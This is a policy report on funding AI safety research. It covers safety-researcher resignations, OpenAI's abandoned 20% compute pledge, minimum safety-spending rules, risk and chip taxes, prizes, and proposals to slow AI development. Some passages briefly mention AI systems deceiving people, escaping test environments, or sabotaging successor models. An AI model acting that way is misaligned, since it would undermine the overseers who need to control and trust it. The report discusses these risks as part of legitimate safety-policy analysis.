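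Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew the most attention. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, so he was a capability researcher and his departure did not directly reduce safety research. He left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Giving up that money makes his sincerity easier to believe. But he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, and his warning was about what competition would lead to later.

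Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that this resignation differed from earlier ones because important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed with the departing researcher. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment stress-testing team there. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he also said he considered the risk from present models low.

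Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before he published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* on 11 September (Benton, 2026). He was about to join METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. In the essay, he says that competition pushes all leading developers to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. Most of the race models predict this, and Benton makes the claim as someone who worked on a developer's safety team. But he gives no figures for what Anthropic spent on safety or should have spent.

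Resignations are weak evidence of how much developers spend on safety, since the people who leave are usually the least satisfied. Hubinger's statement may be stronger evidence, because he had to keep working with the colleagues and managers who read it.

### Whether to leave or stay

In October, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, asked staff at frontier AI companies to resign. His essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), argues that safety work inside these companies does too little to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he says that it and similar groups lack people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

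Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay at a developer, especially the information and resources its staff have. MATS found that researchers outside the leading developers cannot study how to build safety methods into commercial models without making the models worse at other things.

The case for leaving an AI developer is fairly simple for capability researchers, because their departure slows the developer slightly until it finds a replacement. The case for safety researchers to leave depends heavily on who would replace them.

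Suppose Ana produces 10 units of safety research a year at a developer and would produce 7 at a charity with less compute. If she moves to the charity, the developer will hire Ben, who would produce 8 there. If Ben would otherwise have had an unrelated job, her move raises the total from 10 to 15. If he would otherwise have produced 7 at another safety charity, the total falls from 17 to 15. The shortage of senior safety researchers makes the second case more likely.

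This leaves out some benefits of independence. People outside a developer can criticise it freely, and Benton argues that without outside scrutiny a company could lose control of its systems and the public would never know. But if every worried employee left, the people who worried least would make the decisions inside the company.

Staff also have bargaining power while they stay, because they are expensive to replace. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Researchers could use the same threat to demand a larger safety budget or a slower release. It would work only if many of them acted together, and those who resign one at a time give up that power.

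### Whether AI can do the research

If AI could do safety research, funders could buy compute instead of waiting years for new researchers to train. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) by having AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

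This is strong evidence that AI can already do a useful part of the work. But all ten failures were measurable, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a future system would try to escape human control, and methods that work on small models may not work on much larger ones.

AI seems to be much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would score 50% on average, but with so few pairs, a model that guessed would score 60% or more about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%. The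 human figure also shows that experts often disagree about what good research is.

A shortage of judgment would limit how much automation could speed up the field. Suppose choosing and checking the work takes 30% of a project's time and carrying it out takes 70%. If AI makes the second part ten times faster, the whole project gets only 2.7 times faster. Even if carrying out the work took no time, the project would be 3.3 times faster.

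The people MATS interviewed expected that within two to five years, demand for junior technical staff would fall and judgment about research would become more valuable. They had also found that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do, because juniors often accept bad code. If organisations stop hiring juniors because AI does their work, fewer people will get the experience they need to become senior, which could worsen the shortage of supervisors in the long run.

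AI speeds up capability research as well as safety research. In the week Anthropic measured, 12% of the compute for its AI-run research went to safety. If automation speeds up all of this research equally, safety research will therefore not catch up with capability research.

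## Policies meant to raise spending on safety

If AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, safety's share of the work will rise only if developers decide to raise it or someone makes them. Developers have made voluntary promises. Governments could also set a legal minimum for safety spending, tax developers for the risks they create, fund safety research themselves, or slow capability research.

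### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

A developer that would spend more on safety if its rivals did the same can be the first to pledge an increase and hope that they follow. A pledge costs taxpayers nothing, but the developer can break it.

The best-known example is OpenAI's 2023 promise to give its new alignment team, Superalignment, 20% of the company's compute over four years. About six people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips, although it never got close to the promised amount. The team's two leaders resigned in May 2024, shortly before OpenAI disbanded it. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware.

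The wording of OpenAI's promise could be read in several ways. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI later told US senators that it had meant safety work across the whole company, which would let it count many more projects.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, a fifth of the original amount would be 2.5% of the total by the fourth year.

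A similar pledge might be easier to keep now, because a company could count safety monitoring toward it. OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the monitoring covered everything OpenAI does, the company could count a sixth of its compute as safety compute without doing any more research. Monitoring makes AI systems safer, but it doesn't produce new methods that other developers can use.

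### Requiring a minimum share

A legal minimum for safety spending would bind every developer, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival by complying. Gan notes that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's measured share is 6% of research compute, less than a fifth of what they called for, although shares of compute and budget are not directly comparable.

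Under a rule requiring a developer to spend a third of its research budget on safety, the developer would have to spend 50 cents on safety for every dollar it spent on capability research. The rule would discourage capability research much as a 50% tax would, except that the developer would choose how to spend the money.

A fixed share could easily be too high or too low. If the leading developers spent $25 billion a year on research compute, as in the earlier example, a third of that would be about $8.3 billion a year. In the worked example, the socially optimal total was $4.6 billion if safety is cheap and $35 billion if it is expensive. At $8.3 billion a year, spending would exceed the optimum within a year in the first case and take more than four years to reach it in the second.

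The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* has a more detailed plan. Each developer would have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. A developer could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, compared with the 50% that Gan assumes for today, so the plan would slow capability research as well as raise spending on safety. Developers would still earn money from customers, but customers would wait longer for better models.

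The plan would also need rules against evasion. For example, a developer could have another company use its models to generate training data and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

### Calling capability research safety research

Suppose a developer gives 5% of its compute to safety and the law requires 25%. It could move a fifth of its compute to new safety projects, or it could relabel some of its capability projects as safety. A regulator would struggle to tell the difference, because the developer knows far more about its own projects and many of them serve both purposes.

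The AI Futures Project would have auditors check whether a developer had published the work it counted as safety research, which is much easier than judging the work's purpose. Suppose a capability project costs $100 million and would earn the developer $300 million if it kept the results secret, but only $60 million if its rivals could use them too. If the developer labeled the project safety research, it would make a $200 million profit under a rule that allowed secrecy but lose $40 million under one that required publication.

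Requiring publication also has drawbacks. Developers who have to publish their code may keep their best models out of the experiments, so the research would reveal less about the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions. It would start with a minimum of about 5%, which is low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capability research. Any capability advances that developers published would also reach foreign rivals.

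A publication rule also cannot ensure that the research is useful. A developer could meet its quota by running huge, uninformative tests, or by studying only the kinds of reliability that its customers already pay for.

Knowing how much safety research advances capabilities would help a regulator set the minimum. In one version of Gan's model, a regulator that must set the shares in advance could end up with 5.9 percentage points more catastrophe risk than necessary. Learning whether safety work also advances capability would remove that excess, but learning whether the work is productive would not reduce it.

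Evaluators working inside the company could limit relabelling without making everything public. They could read the records of each computing job, talk to staff, and estimate how much a "safety" project had improved the product. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI started a pilot in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The pilot covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so the evaluators would need a wider remit to audit a safety budget.

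The White House accord also calls for each company to have outside auditors, its own oversight team and an independent board committee, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. But it doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, so a company could pick an undemanding auditor.

### Charging for risk

A tax on risk would address the harm that developers might do to others. The earlier calculation for an insurance backstop showed that even a charge set too low could lead to most of the optimal safety spending, as long as the charge fell when the developer became safer.

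That calculation assumed the developer and the government agreed about the danger. In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues worked out which taxes would be efficient, but warned that these taxes would be hard to apply if developers had limited liability or different beliefs about the risk. In the 2026 version of their paper, they show that taxes generally fail when the regulator cannot observe what developers believe.

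For example, suppose a developer would earn $3 billion by releasing a model. The regulator thinks the model has a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of harm, which is an expected loss of $5 billion, and promises to tax the developer for whatever harm occurs. The developer thinks the chance is only 0.1%, so it expects to pay $0.5 billion in tax and releases the model.

The regulator could multiply the tax by ten if it knew how optimistic the developer was, but the developer has no reason to tell it. An upfront charge of $5 billion would stop this release. But the developer also decides how much testing to do first, based on what it expects the tests to find, so a charge based only on the regulator's beliefs would still lead to the wrong amount of testing. This is why Guerreiro and colleagues prefer direct control over testing and release.

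### Taxing chips to pay for research

Governments can count AI chips much more easily than they can measure risk. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and use the revenue to fund safety research. He leaves the question open in the paper, but he suggested the idea again in the interview with Gilson.

If companies bought $400 billion of chips a year, a 1% tax on those purchases would raise about $4 billion, more than twice the cautious estimate of this year's philanthropic funding. The tax would barely slow AI development. Its main purpose would be to fund a public good, and the companies that profit most from AI would bear much of the cost.

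The economist Brian Albrecht opposes compute taxes because they reduce output. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Compute tax* (2026) defends such a tax as an emergency way to pay for a social safety net, but concedes that the economic losses would be significant. The size of the losses depends on the tax rate. By a standard rough formula, if a 1% price rise cuts chip purchases by 1%, a 1% tax would waste about $20 million a year in lost trade, while a 10% tax would waste about $2 billion. At the higher rate, some of the lost output might also be dangerous capability research, and preventing that research would count as a benefit.

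A chip tax would apply to harmless and dangerous uses alike, so a hospital or a safety charity would pay the same rate as a developer training a risky model. A government could exempt chips used for safety research, but companies would then have a new reason to relabel other work as safety research. A high tax could also push data centres abroad.

The money might not reach good research either. From 1983 to 2014, American nuclear utilities paid fees into a fund for the permanent disposal of their waste. The fund now holds more than $40 billion, and the country still has no permanent site for that waste. An AI safety fund could similarly collect money faster than it could spend it well, since the field is short of senior researchers and grantmakers.

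### Grants, prizes and promises to buy

Public grants, such as those from the UK's Alignment Project, pay for research that no single developer would fund because its rivals would share the benefits. Grants suit early research, where nobody can describe the result in advance, but the funder bears the loss if a project fails and may pay for work that would have happened anyway.

Funders who offer prizes pay only if the work succeeds. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering $5 million to $20 million to whoever gets leading AI developers to inspect one another under independent supervision. Before a model's release, the inspections would look for security problems such as an AI system escaping from its test environment. Jaan Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more if other funders put in twice as much.

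Mutual inspection has a good precedent, since American nuclear operators already inspect one another's plants. But the $20 million prize is about 0.015% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June, and would hardly persuade a developer to show its secrets to a rival. The prize is more likely to help if a developer is already willing and needs someone to organise the inspection. The fund will also consider grants for people preparing an inspection, which would help those who cannot afford to work for months in the hope of a prize.

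A funder can also reward work after it has proved useful. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, had paid $75,000 for existing work by the end of September. With retroactive prizes, the funder doesn't have to define success beforehand, but researchers have to trust that the funder will pay.

In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a product that does not exist yet. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The vaccines were already nearly ready, so the money mainly encouraged manufacturers to supply more doses.

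Nobody appears to have made such a commitment for AI safety. A government might promise $500 million for a tool that reliably detects deceptive AI models and that every developer may use. A company with a 20% chance of success would then be willing to spend up to $100 million on the attempt. But it would be hard to write a test of whether a tool qualifies. A company might build a tool that passed the government's benchmark but failed on the next generation of models, and the government would still have to pay.

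### Slowing down to give safety research time

Amodei's call for a slower pace also addresses competition between developers. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment research. He would also use the time for interpretability, testing and more careful operations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study.

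His plan begins with evaluators inside each company, like the supervisors who work inside some banks. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

A delay can raise total safety spending even if yearly budgets stay the same. Suppose society spends $3 billion a year on safety, roughly this year's philanthropy plus the earlier hypothetical figure for developers' compute. A one-year delay would add $3 billion before the danger arrives. In the model at the start of this report, that would remove 95% of the remaining risk if k is $1 billion, but only 6% if k is $50 billion. The benefit would be larger if developers also moved staff and compute into safety, but a speed limit alone would not make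 them do that.

The AI Futures Project describes two other ways to slow down. Developers could be barred from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training, which would delay when a dangerous model could sabotage its successor. Or independent assessors could estimate each developer's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government could cap that chance at about 1% a month.

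That cap is very high. If three developers each ran a 1% risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40% after 17 months and 60% after 30. A government that used the cap to prolong the dangerous period would therefore have to keep lowering it.

A risk cap would reward developers for choosing safer methods, while most of the extra time gained from a fixed compute share would come early on, when models are weaker and that time is worth less. A compute share is cruder, but it would be harder to abuse than a risk cap, which depends on assessors' judgments. Companies could pressure assessors to change those judgments, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

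### The case against slowing down

Foreign rivals might overtake a country that slowed down alone. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It expects China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods. If that estimate is right, the United States could gain some time for safety without losing its lead. The United States could gain much less time if Chinese developers depend less on American work than the estimate assumes.

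Amodei would protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and making models harder to steal. Those measures could make cooperation harder. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's Global Times called his proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. If AI would prevent a million deaths a year, a one-year delay would lead to a million deaths. But the delay would save more lives than that on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that now occur each year, a reduction of 0.75 points would be enough. People who think AI is dangerous can therefore accept large losses from delay, but only if the delay makes AI safer.

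Policy analysts Fist and Khan argue in *Should we pace AI self-improvement* that limiting automated AI research need not slow innovation overall. Companies could use the same staff and compute to spread existing AI through the economy, or to strengthen defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses. This would work best if existing models still have many unused applications.

Fist and Khan worry more about bad rules. If AI suddenly became much more dangerous, politicians might rush into a drastic measure, such as the proposed ban on AI data centres, which would also block useful AI. They want the government to prepare now by tracking how much AI research is automated, hiring experts and developing ways to verify what companies are doing. Those steps would cost little if the danger turned out to be small. They also want to extend America's lead, though one reader objected that this could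 speed up the research that pacing is meant to restrain.

### What is in force in December 2026

No government appears to require developers to spend a minimum amount on safety research. The closest laws are transparency laws, which California, New York and Illinois have passed with Anthropic's support, according to Amodei. He wanted developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Disclosure may encourage spending by making neglect easier to see, but a company can comply and still spend very little on safety.

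| Measure | Problem it addresses | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State transparency laws | Outsiders cannot see how careful a developer is | Law in California, New York and Illinois |
| White House accord | The same | Voluntary |
| Evaluators inside companies | Relabelling and distrust between rivals | Voluntary at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Public research grants | Rivals share the benefits of research | In use |
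| Inspection prize | Distrust between rivals | Open, with no deadline |
| Advance purchase commitment | Rivals share the benefits of research | None for AI safety |
| Minimum safety shares | Competition and harm to others | Proposed |
| Chip tax for safety research | Rivals share the benefits of research | Suggested by Jones |
| Limits on the speed of development | Competition | Proposed |
| OpenAI's 20% for Superalignment | Competition | Abandoned in 2024 |

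*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a federal law that would combine risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and broader pacing. Amodei wants the law to leave developers' existing liability intact and let states pass stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

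States' power to set their own AI safety requirements is still in dispute. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have banned state AI regulation without creating federal rules to replace it. Newer proposals include some federal rules, but a broad ban could still stop a state from requiring more safety work than federal law does.
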